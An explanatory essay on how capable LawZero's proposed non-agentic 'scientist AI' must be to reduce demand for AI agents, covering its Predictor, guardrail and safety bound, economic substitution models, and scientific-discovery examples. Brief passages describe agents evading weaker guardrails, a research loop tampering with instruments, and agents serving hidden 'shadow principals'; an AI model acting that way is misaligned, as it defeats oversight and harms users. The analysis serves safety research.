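# How capable a non-agentic scientist AI must be to replace demand for AI agents

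## What a scientist AI is, and why its required capability is disputed

A scientist AI is a proposed AI system that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and explains its estimates, but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, set out the idea with colleagues in February 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act over many steps to reach a goal. A few months later he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build one.

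The project rests partly on the hope that a scientist AI would reduce demand for agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that companies and countries race towards agents because agents promise large benefits, and that global limits would be easier to agree on if people could get many of those benefits more safely. That only works if people use the safer system where they would otherwise have used an agent, and it is disputed how capable the system must be for them to do so. It might only need to be good enough for a particular job, which could be achievable on a modest budget, or it might need to match the frontier, meaning the most capable general systems of the day, which looks much harder.

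### Intelligence without agency

Bengio and colleagues trace the danger of agents to three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, so it is goal-directed. A classifier trained only to fit the observed data is not goal-directed, but one trained with errors on one class counted double is.

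All three come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all of them to pose the risk of humans losing control, so removing any one removes most of that risk. One could limit intelligence by confining a system to a narrow field, such as reading medical scans. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, instead describes a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances (it returns probabilities and explanations) and, if the design works, no goal-directedness. Because this design doesn't restrict subject matter, the system could have generality, meaning competence across most kinds of intellectual task, without being an agent, which is why anyone expects it to compete with agents.

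The line between agents and non-agents may not be so firm. On the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argued that a program trained only to classify chess moves by quality becomes an agent as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". The critic seems right about the effect of the label. But the later version of the proposal relies mostly on how the system learns, and its designers concede that someone can build an agent around a predictor that has no goals.

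It is also unclear whether a system without agency could become fully general. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, argues that the advantages of agency for learning and problem-solving were a key driver of the development of intelligence in nature, and the same may be true of machines. The evolutionary record is fairly weak evidence here, since animals had no written text to learn from. Fornasiere and colleagues point to large language models as a sign of how much human text already contains about how the world works. The working paper makes a stronger point about users, who often cannot specify in advance every plan and sub-goal that a problem requires. With an agent, they only need to specify the end goal.

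### One question, step by step

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the fullest specification so far. Suppose a medical researcher asks such a system how likely it is that a certain compound slows a lung disease. (The compound and its numbers are invented, but the steps are those of the specification.)

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that a language model trained to imitate human text can pick up goal-directedness, because some of the people who wrote that text were expressing goals. The 2026 design therefore converts every source in the training data into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems are recorded as facts, and everything else is recorded as a "communication act". For example, the data set contains "the manufacturer claimed, in a press release of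 March 2025, that the compound slows the disease" rather than "the compound slows the disease". This record is true even if the claim is false. Whether the compound works becomes a latent variable, which nobody has observed directly and the system has to infer.

The Predictor then takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a number Q(*y* | *x*) between 0 and 1. This number is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability one would reach by starting from a broad prior over causal explanations of the world and updating it on every record in the data set. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The output is the estimated probability that the statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model computes probabilities for which word comes next.

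For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, generates latent statements that bear on the answer, such as "the compound reaches the lung in an effective dose". When a source makes a claim, one of these statements must be about whether the claim is true, which pushes the Predictor to learn about the world as well as about what people say. The Predictor then assigns the probabilities. Suppose it gives the statement about the dose a probability of 0.6, and the compound a 0.5 chance of working if that statement is true and 0.05 if it is false. The combined answer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Real questions involve too many latent statements to sum over, so the system samples several small sets and averages the results. The researcher can read the sampled statements as an explanation.

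Between the number and the researcher stands the scaffold: ordinary, inspectable code that decides when to call the Predictor and what to do with its output. Before releasing 0.32 it runs a guardrail check, which uses the Predictor again to estimate how probable some listed harm H is if the answer goes out, and how probable H is if nothing goes out. The scaffold withholds the answer when

log-odds(H, if released) − log-odds(H, if withheld) > α,

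where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and the designers choose the threshold α. The lung question would presumably pass. LawZero contrasts it with a user who asks whether a procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. In that toy example the Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of success, the guardrail puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30%, and the scaffold returns only the symbol "noprediction".

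What is supposed to keep goals out of the Predictor is a rule about training. The data set is fixed, the score depends only on how well the Predictor's probabilities account for it, and nothing that happens after somebody uses an answer feeds back into the same training run. The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, a standard way of making agents. From this and other conditions Bengio and colleagues derive a bound:

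probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the factor by which training might raise that share. R is expected to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. C is expected to be small because training carries no direct signal about consequences. The inequality itself is a theorem that holds when C is bounded, but the arguments that C and R are small are informal, though detailed.

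So the scientist AI exists as a specification with proofs that depend on assumptions. Much depends on converting sources into records, but the paper only lists requirements for this step and gives no finished algorithm. The bound does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute, or agents built on top of the Predictor. When LawZero (2026) announced the paper in July, it called the result a formal case "resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

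Any claim about how capable a scientist AI will be is a forecast, because LawZero had not reported a trained one by late November 2026. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity. In late July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. This suggests that most of that work lay ahead. In September, when Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, LawZero (2026) still wrote that the system "is being developed". Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article published in November, puts the first working products in 2027.

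### What people would use it for

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues named three uses:

- a research tool that helps human scientists form and weigh hypotheses, in medicine for example;
- a guardrail that checks the actions an agent proposes and blocks those with too high a probability of harm;
- an aid to AI research, for building still more capable systems without relying on agents to do it.

According to Be Giant, the guardrail comes first in LawZero's plans and would monitor systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This use fits least well with the hope of replacing agents, because a guardrail is only needed if agents are in use.

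### The cheap-entry argument

Could a body with far less money than the leading AI companies build a scientist AI that takes work away from agents? The case for saying yes, the cheap-entry argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Efficiency gains and open weights lower the cost of reaching a given capability.
2. A modest budget can therefore reach some level of capability, L.
3. At level L, people will use the system in place of agents.
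4. So a modest budget can reduce reliance on agents.

Premise 1 is easy to grant in general. Better methods and hardware let a builder reach the same performance for less money, and open weights (model parameters that anyone may download, run and retrain) let a newcomer avoid training a model from scratch. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* presents a general-purpose model for professional work and describes the compute and staff it required as "substantially lower than commonly thought". This is the company's account of its own product, but the direction of the claim is plausible.

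The premise is weaker for a scientist AI, because open weights help only a builder who starts from them. The 2026 specification does not start the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, except in experiments, because its safety guarantees rely on training with the converted records. The 2025 plan also included a short-term guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, with weaker assurances of safety. A builder with little money can therefore start from open weights and give up part of the safety case, or pay to train from scratch.

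The main disagreement is over premise 3, which is neither true nor false until L is specified. If L is the ability to return a rough weather forecast, premise 3 is false for nearly everything people want from agents. If L is the ability to match the best agent at every intellectual task, premise 3 is much more plausible, but premise 2 becomes very hard to believe. The argument needs a single level that is low enough for premise 2 and high enough for premise 3. No such level has been named, which is easy to miss because each premise sounds reasonable under a different value of L.

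Whether there is such a level depends on the kind of bar a use sets. A *sufficiency bar* is a fixed level of performance at which a system serves the use well enough. For example, a hospital pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact has little reason to switch to a more accurate system once her current system's error rate is below what the hospital tolerates. A *parity bar* is performance equal to that of the best rival system, so it rises as the rival improves. Two companies in a lawsuit face something like this. Each wants analysis at least as good as the other side's, so last year's best system may no longer be good enough if the opponent has this year's best.

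M(*t*) is the capability level that a modest budget reaches at date *t*, and F(*t*) is the frontier level. Under a sufficiency bar, the system needs M(*t*) ≥ *s*, where *s* is a constant. Premise 1 makes M(*t*) rise, so it will eventually pass *s* unless it levels off too early, and the cheap-entry argument needs only enough time. Under a parity bar, the system needs M(*t*) ≥ F(*t*). Premise 1 supports the argument much less in this case, because frontier developers get the same efficiency gains and also spend more, so the gap between M(*t*) and F(*t*) can persist even if capability gets cheaper every year.

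In 2025 Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the scientist AI, required a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, since otherwise the agent might find a way around it. A guardrail for frontier agents would therefore need frontier-level capability.

The 2026 specification calls for wide safety margins and abstention where the Predictor approximates its target poorly. A scientist AI with too little compute, if it worked as intended, would therefore give more cautious probabilities and decline to answer more often than one with ample compute. This might not bother a user with a modest fixed need, but it might bother someone who has an agent that always produces an answer, even if the agent's answers are less trustworthy.

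Bengio and colleagues argue that a scientist AI would, in principle, lose no predictive power compared with a language model. One can query the Predictor for the probability that a given text continues with a given word, which recovers everything a language model predicts. They have not tested this on a trained system, and the argument assumes the same data set and compute as a standard language model. If a scientist AI must match frontier models, it would therefore need a frontier model's compute, which a modest budget cannot buy.

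## What it means to displace demand for agents

The third premise of the cheap-entry argument is that people will use a scientist AI in place of agents. This could happen on very different scales:

- a single task: a toxicologist asks a scientist AI whether a compound is likely to damage the liver, instead of having an agent look into it;
- an application: her laboratory stops using agents for toxicology altogether;
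- a market: companies use fewer agents in drug development than they would have without the scientist AI;
- strategic displacement: developers or governments build or permit fewer powerful agents.

A scientist AI that displaces agents on one scale may not displace them on a larger one. An application includes many tasks. The toxicology laboratory may also need somebody to order tests, chase suppliers and file results. If it keeps an agent for those jobs, it can use the same agent to assess compounds at little extra cost, and may do so even if the scientist AI would assess them slightly better. Across a market, agent providers who lose some laboratories can cut their prices and win others. Developers also sell the same general model into many markets, so losing one may not change what they build.

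Customer demand is only part of the pressure to build agents. Bengio and colleagues attribute the race to build them partly to national security and developers' psychology, neither of which would change much if commercial demand fell. They also argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems, and that only global coordination can stop this.

Strategic displacement might start with governments restricting agents, which would force users to switch. The scientist AI would then only need to reduce the losses from the restriction enough for governments to accept it, even if it didn't outperform agents at anything. This seems more plausible than waiting for users in every market to switch by choice, but a country that expects a military advantage from agents may refuse to restrict them however good the scientist AI is.

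### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes if improving one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. Trains and planes between the same two cities are mostly substitutes, while planes and airport hotels are complements. A scientist AI can displace demand for agents only if it is mostly a substitute for them, and there is a good economic argument that it could be a complement instead.

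Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define prediction as using existing data to fill in missing information, which covers most of what a scientist AI would do. They argue that a prediction has value only if it informs a decision, so every prediction task is a "perfect complement" to a decision task. Cheaper prediction therefore tends to increase the value of whoever or whatever makes the decision. They were writing about human jobs, but the argument also applies to AI agents because agents make decisions too.

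Two of their examples show that better prediction can either make a human decision-maker more productive or increase the return to automating the action. During brain surgery, one company's pen-like camera predicts whether a patch of tissue contains cancer, but the surgeon still decides what to cut. If a car predicts a collision a fraction of a second before a person could, the warning is worth much more when a machine also controls the brakes, because the driver reacts too slowly.

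Sometimes one predictor has both effects. Google's Smart Reply suggests three replies to an email, and within weeks of becoming a default setting in 2018 it generated 10% of Gmail responses. Executive assistants typically draft replies for someone else to approve, so Smart Reply automates that part of their job entirely. Receptionists and loan clerks also answer routine correspondence, but Agrawal and colleagues expect them to keep deciding what to send.

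Cheaper prediction can also replace human predictors, such as the people who forecast demand for a retailer, or make it feasible to attempt decisions that were previously too uncertain. Neither effect displaces an AI agent, so a scientist AI could have millions of users without reducing demand for agents.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that whether better prediction helps a person or a machine depends on judgement, which means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. They use the example of card fraud, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. If a bank's system gives a $200 purchase a 5% chance of being fraudulent, approving it has an expected loss of 0.05 × $200 = $10. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in fees and goodwill, refusing has an expected loss of 0.95 × $20 = $19, and the bank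 should approve. If refusing an honest customer costs only $5, the expected loss from refusing is $4.75, and the bank should refuse, even though the prediction is the same.

A bank can work out these payoffs once and write them into software that handles every purchase. The payoffs are harder to set in advance for a patient with a mass in the liver. A machine can estimate the chance that the mass is malignant, but somebody still has to judge what a biopsy is worth to this patient if the mass is malignant and if it is benign.

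In the formal model, the world can be in any of N states, ordered from most to least likely, where state *i* has probability μᵢ. Acting on good judgement is worth G on average, and a safe default action is worth S, which is less. The expected value of a decision is

G × (μ₁ + … + μₖ) + λ × G × (μₖ₊₁ + … + μₘ) + S × (μₘ₊₁ + … + μ_N).

In states 1 to *k*, the machine can predict the state and somebody already knows the best action, so the machine can act. In states *k*+1 to *m*, the machine can predict the state, but a person has to work out what to do. This takes time, so λ, which is below 1, discounts the payoff. In the remaining states, prediction is too coarse to help, and a machine can apply the default.

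Better prediction increases *m*, which initially creates more work for human judgement, as the scientist AI's advocates want. But Agrawal and colleagues add that people could then study those human judgements and program them into machines, which increases *k*. A scientist AI could therefore support human decision-makers for a few years while also making agents easier to develop.

The model assumes that only humans can supply new judgement, which may be going out of date. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to infer preferences that people haven't stated. An agent might notice, for instance, that a house buyer keeps favouring homes near parks. But a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem argues that people often discover what they want only by seeing outcomes, so they keep revising their instructions. If so, agents will more easily take over tasks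 with simple objectives. Shahidi and colleagues compare a home seller, who mostly trades price against speed, with a buyer who cares about dozens of things at once. An adviser probably has a better chance of displacing an agent when the client is the buyer.

### A rule for choosing between them

Shahidi and colleagues describe demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people want the result and get no pleasure from watching an agent compile prices for gas grills. They expect people to use agents either to make better decisions or to make decisions of similar, perhaps even lower, quality with much less effort. Any comparison with a scientist AI therefore has to include effort. A simple rule is that a user prefers the scientist AI when

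q_s·V − p_s − w·h > q_a·V − p_a − r.

*V* is the value of completing the task, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. The chance of success is *q_s* with the scientist AI and *q_a* with the agent, and their prices are *p_s* and *p_a*. A person spends *h* hours, at a cost of *w* per hour, acting on the scientist AI's answer. The agent's side has no such term because *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents as able to carry out long and complex tasks with little direct human oversight. It includes *r*, the expected loss from agent misconduct.

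q_s is the chance that the whole task succeeds, which can be far lower than the accuracy of the answer. For example, a correct collision warning has a q_s near zero if the driver cannot brake in time.

Take some invented numbers. A task is worth $1,000. The agent succeeds 80% of the time and costs $20, so it is worth $780 to the user before any misconduct. The scientist AI succeeds 85% of the time and costs $5, and human time costs $60 an hour. With r = 0, the comparison depends on the hours as follows:

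| Human hours (*h*) | Value with scientist AI | Value with agent | q_s needed to match the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $845 | $780 | 0.785 |
| 1 | $785 | $780 | 0.845 |
| 3 | $665 | $780 | 0.965 |
| 5 | $545 | $780 | 1.085 |

With one hour of human work, the scientist AI is worth $5 more to the user than the agent. With five hours, it is worth $235 less, and is the better choice only if the agent's expected loss from misconduct is greater than that. Each extra hour raises the success rate the scientist AI needs to match the agent by six percentage points. At five hours, it would need to succeed 108.5% of the time, so no level of capability would be enough on its own.

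More generally, even a perfect adviser (q_s = 1) loses when *h* exceeds

((1 − q_a)·V + p_a − p_s + r) / w.

In this example, the limit is $215 divided by $60 per hour, or about 3.6 hours. It falls as agents improve. If the agent succeeded 95% of the time, the limit for a perfect adviser would be about 65 minutes.

This complicates the search for a single level L at which people will switch. For some tasks L doesn't exist, because the obstacle is human labour rather than the quality of the answers. Better answers may reduce *h* somewhat, for example by giving clearer instructions. The obvious way to eliminate it is to let software act on the answers, but that would make the system an agent.

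### Changing the example

The rule assumes that nobody checks the agent's work, which is unfair to the scientist AI. Suppose the user spends two hours checking, at the same $60 an hour. The agent's value drops to $660, and the success rate that the scientist AI needs at five hours falls from an impossible 1.085 to 0.965. At its original 85% success rate, the scientist AI still loses, and it would win only if checking took more than about 3.9 hours. Checking presumably also catches some errors, which would increase q_a or reduce r, so these figures are if anything too generous to the scientist AI. If a scientist AI checked the agent's work for the user, it would make the agent more attractive.

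Higher stakes favour the more accurate scientist AI only if the human work it requires stays short relative to the task's value. If the task is worth $10,000 and everything else stays the same, the 85% scientist AI can require up to about 8.6 hours of human work and still compete. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on early in high-stakes markets such as property and job search, where many people already hire human intermediaries. This is consistent with the calculation because evaluating houses or employers also takes a lot of time.

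The comparison also changes when someone has many tasks. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tools, which augment a person's abilities, from agents, which act as delegates, and argues that the power of agents comes partly from how many one can run. A company with 200 of the one-hour tasks each week would gain $5 on each by choosing the scientist AI, but it would need five full-time people to act on the answers. If recruiting and managing them raised the cost of human time from $60 to more than $65 an hour, the scientist AI would lose its advantage.

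Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily help the scientist AI compete with agents. Sharp and colleagues suggest that falling running costs could make "good enough" agents widely available. If the price of the agent fell to $5, the agent would be worth $795 and would beat the scientist AI even on the one-hour task. The efficiency gains that the cheap-entry argument relies on reduce the price of both systems, but not the price of human time.

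Shahidi and colleagues think tasks that nobody would have attempted without an agent may matter more than those agents take over from people. Suppose a piece of custom software is worth $200 to its user and takes five human hours to produce with the scientist AI. At the same prices and success rates, the agent yields a gain of $140 and the scientist AI a loss of $135. A user with no access to an agent would go without the software. Taking agents away would then reduce demand for them without the scientist AI replacing any of that demand.

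The scientist AI does best when the customer needs only an answer. Agrawal and colleagues describe Blue J Legal, whose software predicts how a court would classify income for tax purposes, with a claimed accuracy of 90%. A client who wants only that prediction has nothing further to do, so *h* is close to zero. In the invented example, the scientist AI would then come out $65 ahead of the agent. Because it is cheaper, it could be less accurate than the agent (78.5% against 80%) and still break even.

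Here a more capable scientist AI does displace more demand for agents, and the difference between a sufficiency bar and a parity bar matters. If the agent improved to 95%, the scientist AI would need 93.5%. But if the client's standard of success is fixed, the agent can't do better than 100%, so the scientist AI never needs more than 98.5%. A litigant has no such ceiling, because q_s falls whenever the other side buys a better system.

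It isn't always obvious which requests belong in this category. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Deep Research, a Google agent that searches the web over many steps and then writes a report. They contrast it with an economist who also ends up with a document, but finds the papers herself and uploads them to an AI system for a summary. A scientist AI would spare her the search if it already held the relevant papers, but would otherwise leave most of it to her. Usage data can help measure how much of the demand for agents is really demand for answers.

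### Losses that fall on other people

In the five-hour example, the scientist AI is the better choice if r exceeds $235. But a buyer will count only the part of r that she expects to bear herself. The case for building a scientist AI is that agents can do serious harm, and that harm may not sway her if it falls mostly on other people.

Some of the harm an agent causes falls on its user. Knowledge Problem notes that people who delegate still face financial, legal and reputational consequences when their agents act badly. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or advertisers, as well as its user. If an AI travel agent picks a worse hotel because the hotel pays a commission, the user bears the loss but may never notice it, so she may not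 consider it next time.

Other losses fall on people who had no part in the choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $300,000 of damage, so r is $300. The user would pay for a tenth of the damage and strangers would bear the rest. Counting all the expected damage, the agent is worth $480 and the scientist AI, at five human hours, is worth $545. But the user subtracts only her own $30 and values the agent at $750, so it is rational for her to choose it, even though everyone together ends up $65 worse off than with the scientist AI.

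Economists call such costs externalities, and agents already create some without any misconduct. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applicants who use AI to send many customised applications, which gives employers more to screen and makes the right candidate harder to find. They also mention that Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, now lets site owners charge agents for each visit. This is a Pigouvian charge, which makes people pay for the costs they impose on others. In the example above, a charge of $270 per task would make the user switch to the scientist AI, and legal liability for the damage could have a similar effect.

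Loss of control is the extreme case. If Bengio and colleagues are right, it could harm everyone alive, yet any one purchase of an agent adds very little to the risk, and the buyer bears only a tiny share of that added risk. Her r would hardly change even if the danger were large and she knew about it. A government deciding whether to permit such agents could count the losses of all its citizens, but it might still ignore harm abroad, which is an argument for making the decision internationally.

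## The level needed for scientific work

Most research involves both deciding what to test and carrying out the tests. A biologist may spend an afternoon choosing which of two explanations to test and the next three months testing it. A scientist AI could help with the choice. Whether it can replace an agent depends on who does the testing and on how good the AI's advice has to be before the testing is worth starting.

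### The research cycle

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle that a scientist AI would share with its users:

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Data | People gather observations | Execution |
| Theories | The system generates competing explanations and gives each a probability | Prediction |
| Choice of experiment | The system looks for experiments that would separate the theories | Prediction |
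| Experiment | People run or simulate it | Execution |
| Result | The new observation joins the data and the probabilities change | Prediction |

Leaving the experiment to people divides the labour, but it is also a safety measure. Bengio and colleagues note that the system could become an agent if its own outputs and each new observation were fed back into the next query. The research cycle comes close to this, except that a person decides whether to run the experiment. If a robotic laboratory ran whatever the system ranked first, the whole loop would pursue information as a goal, and it could score well by tampering with the instruments. Bengio and colleagues want to define experiments in a way that excludes such tampering, and to put a guardrail on the proposals.

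### How good the advice has to be

Suppose the lung compound has reduced scarring in mice, but nobody knows why. It might block an enzyme or reduce inflammation, and the Predictor gives each theory a probability of 0.5 (all the numbers here are invented). The laboratory can run only one of two experiments. Experiment A gives a positive result with probability 0.9 under the enzyme theory and 0.2 under the inflammation theory. For experiment B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5.

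Bengio and colleagues would rank experiments by expected information gain, which is the amount by which the result will, on average, reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. When two theories have probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when the theories are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected gain is

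H(now) − [P(positive) × H(after a positive) + P(negative) × H(after a negative)].

Experiment A has a 0.55 chance of a positive result. A positive result would raise the probability of the enzyme theory to 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, and a negative one would lower it to 0.11, which leaves 0.50 bits. The expected information gain is 1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50), or about 0.40 bits. Experiment B would move the probability only to 0.55 or 0.44, so its expected information gain is about 0.007 bits.

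Now replace the Predictor with a weaker one, whose estimates sit closer to the middle:

| | Good predictor | Weaker predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A: chance of a positive under each theory | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.75 and 0.35 |
| A: expected gain | 0.40 bits | 0.12 bits |
| B: chance of a positive under each theory | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.58 and 0.52 |
| B: expected gain | 0.007 bits | 0.003 bits |

The weaker predictor underestimates the value of A by about 70% but still ranks A far above B. Even if the laboratory wants the most information per dollar, the two predictors disagree only when A costs between about 46 and 54 times as much as B. There is therefore a level of accuracy that is enough for choosing experiments, and in this example it is low. A rival system with more accurate estimates would recommend the same experiment.

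If the laboratory repeats A and the repeats are independent, the good predictor passes 95% confidence in the enzyme theory after two positive results in a row, while the weaker one needs four. Two extra runs are a minor delay if each takes a day, but a serious one if each takes three months. The predictor therefore needs to be better when experiments are slower or more expensive.

The example also favors the weaker predictor by making it underconfident rather than wrong. If it had swapped the figures for A and B, the laboratory would have run a nearly useless experiment. So a cheap system can be vague about probabilities as long as it identifies where the theories make very different predictions.

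A real laboratory has too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator to suggest promising ones. In training, the system repeatedly draws an experiment, a relevant theory and an outcome that the theory might produce, then computes the ratio of the outcome's probability under the theory to its overall probability. For experiment A, the enzyme theory and a positive result, the ratio is 0.9/0.55, and its logarithm is 0.71 bits. Over many draws for experiment A, the logarithms average the 0.40 bits worked out above. One network learns to estimate this average from a description of the experiment, and the generator learns to suggest experiments with high estimates. Because this training uses the system's own predictions, confidently wrong predictions would also train the generator to suggest the wrong experiments.

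### Theories that the system never proposes

Expected information gain only covers theories already on the list. Suppose both theories are false, and a solvent left over in the batch is blocking the enzyme. Experiment A would still be positive with probability 0.9, and two positives would raise the probability of the enzyme theory to 95%.

The laboratory could find the mistake with experiment C, which repeats the mouse test with a purified batch. But C has a 95% chance of success under both listed theories, so its expected information gain is zero and the system has no reason to suggest it. Sharper estimates for the enzyme and inflammation theories wouldn't help. If somebody adds the solvent theory, gives all three theories equal probability, and expects C to succeed only 10% of the time if the solvent is responsible, the expected gain from C rises to 0.57 bits, compared with 0.36 for A.

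Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can guess where the next peak might be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. As a partial remedy, they would give the system every theory that scientists have already proposed. The system would also abstain where its answers are unreliable, and Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that it would judge this from a confidence interval around each probability. Abstaining should help when a theory is slightly wrong in its details, but it is less clear that it would help when the right theory is missing, because the system could be quite confident about the theories it has.

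Generality starts to matter here because the solvent theory comes from chemical manufacturing, and a system that covers only lung biology is unlikely to generate it. A researcher who thinks of the theory can type it in, and even a modest system can then work out its consequences. But a group that relies on its system for new theories, and wants to publish before its rivals, needs a system that finds theories at least as fast as its rivals' systems do.

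Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, makes a broader objection to learning science from fixed data. He argues that discovery depends on knowing what happens when somebody deliberately disturbs a system, and that this knowledge has to come from interaction with the world or from a reliable causal model of it. Taken at face value, this doesn't require an agent. The research cycle includes interaction, though people carry it out, and a causal model is what a scientist AI is supposed to learn. Duraisamy himself wants human judgement to remain a permanent part of such systems. (Whether acting also makes a system more intelligent is a separate dispute.)

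### The case for narrow systems

If most scientific questions stay within one field, a modest budget may be enough. Bengio and colleagues suggest that networks specialised in a single domain "might be sufficient (for now)", or could at least assist researchers. Their best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

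AlphaFold's main test came in 2020 at CASP, a recurring contest in protein structure prediction. The organisers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published, then compared the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold's predictions were close to the measured structures for most of the proteins. It had learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and it made its predictions without planning or acting.

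Biologists still had to check uncertain predictions, find out what a protein does in a living cell, and test whether a drug that binds to it is effective and safe. But a structure can save a lot of time. Duraisamy notes that a single protein crystallography experiment might take months and cost thousands of dollars. A biologist who only needs to know which part of a protein is exposed has little reason to want a more accurate structure, so the level needed here is also a sufficiency bar.

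AlphaFold shows that a narrow predictor can be very useful to science. It provides less evidence about whether such predictors can displace AI agents, because it replaced some laboratory measurement that no AI agents were doing. An agent can now use such a predictor as a tool, which makes the two complements.

Narrow systems may not always be cheap either. For problems that need a more creative, general approach, Bengio and colleagues propose distilling narrow systems from a more powerful general scientist AI. The general system would generate training material for the narrow ones, so somebody would have to pay for the general system first.

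Developers of agents are targeting a different market. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Cool calls AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" but describes the company's aim as embedding AI in the daily work of scientific teams. Agents would take over the analysis, coordination and experimentation that slow laboratories down. Anthropic has a reason to stress this need because it sells agents, but the need is familiar to people who work in laboratories.

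### Hypotheses, proteins and an enzyme

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research objective, and the agents generate hypotheses and use a tournament to select and improve the better ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that the hypotheses kept improving as the system used more computing power, although this improvement was measured by automated evaluations. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might be repurposed and drug combinations that might work together. Experiments in vitro, outside a living body, supported these suggestions, but such experiments do not establish that the drugs help patients.

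Co-Scientist produces a list of hypotheses, and the evidence for them came from laboratory experiments. A scaffold could probably run a similar tournament with a scientist AI, using the Explainer to generate candidates and the Predictor to score them. So Co-Scientist's results are evidence that a long search is valuable, but much weaker evidence that the system doing the search needs its own goals.

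A laboratory that can test many candidates doesn't need the best possible list of them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that agents running two of its models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with minimal human involvement after the initial prompt, and that over 20% of the designs worked. If each of 20 designs has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. If a system half as good gives each design a 10% chance, it is about 88%. These estimates are too high for some real targets, because Anthropic's success rate ranged from 90% on some to zero on others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the company reported the results itself, though two outside laboratories did the testing.

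In September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* made a larger claim, that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They then narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*.

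One agent noticed "by eye" a row of short DNA repeats beside one of the genes, in a virus that infects bacteria (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists built the system in their laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short RNAs.

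The "gene-editing tool" in the Financial Express headline is premature because nobody yet knows what the system does. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic released it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims that the wider system, which includes the repeats and a protein of unknown function, is new.

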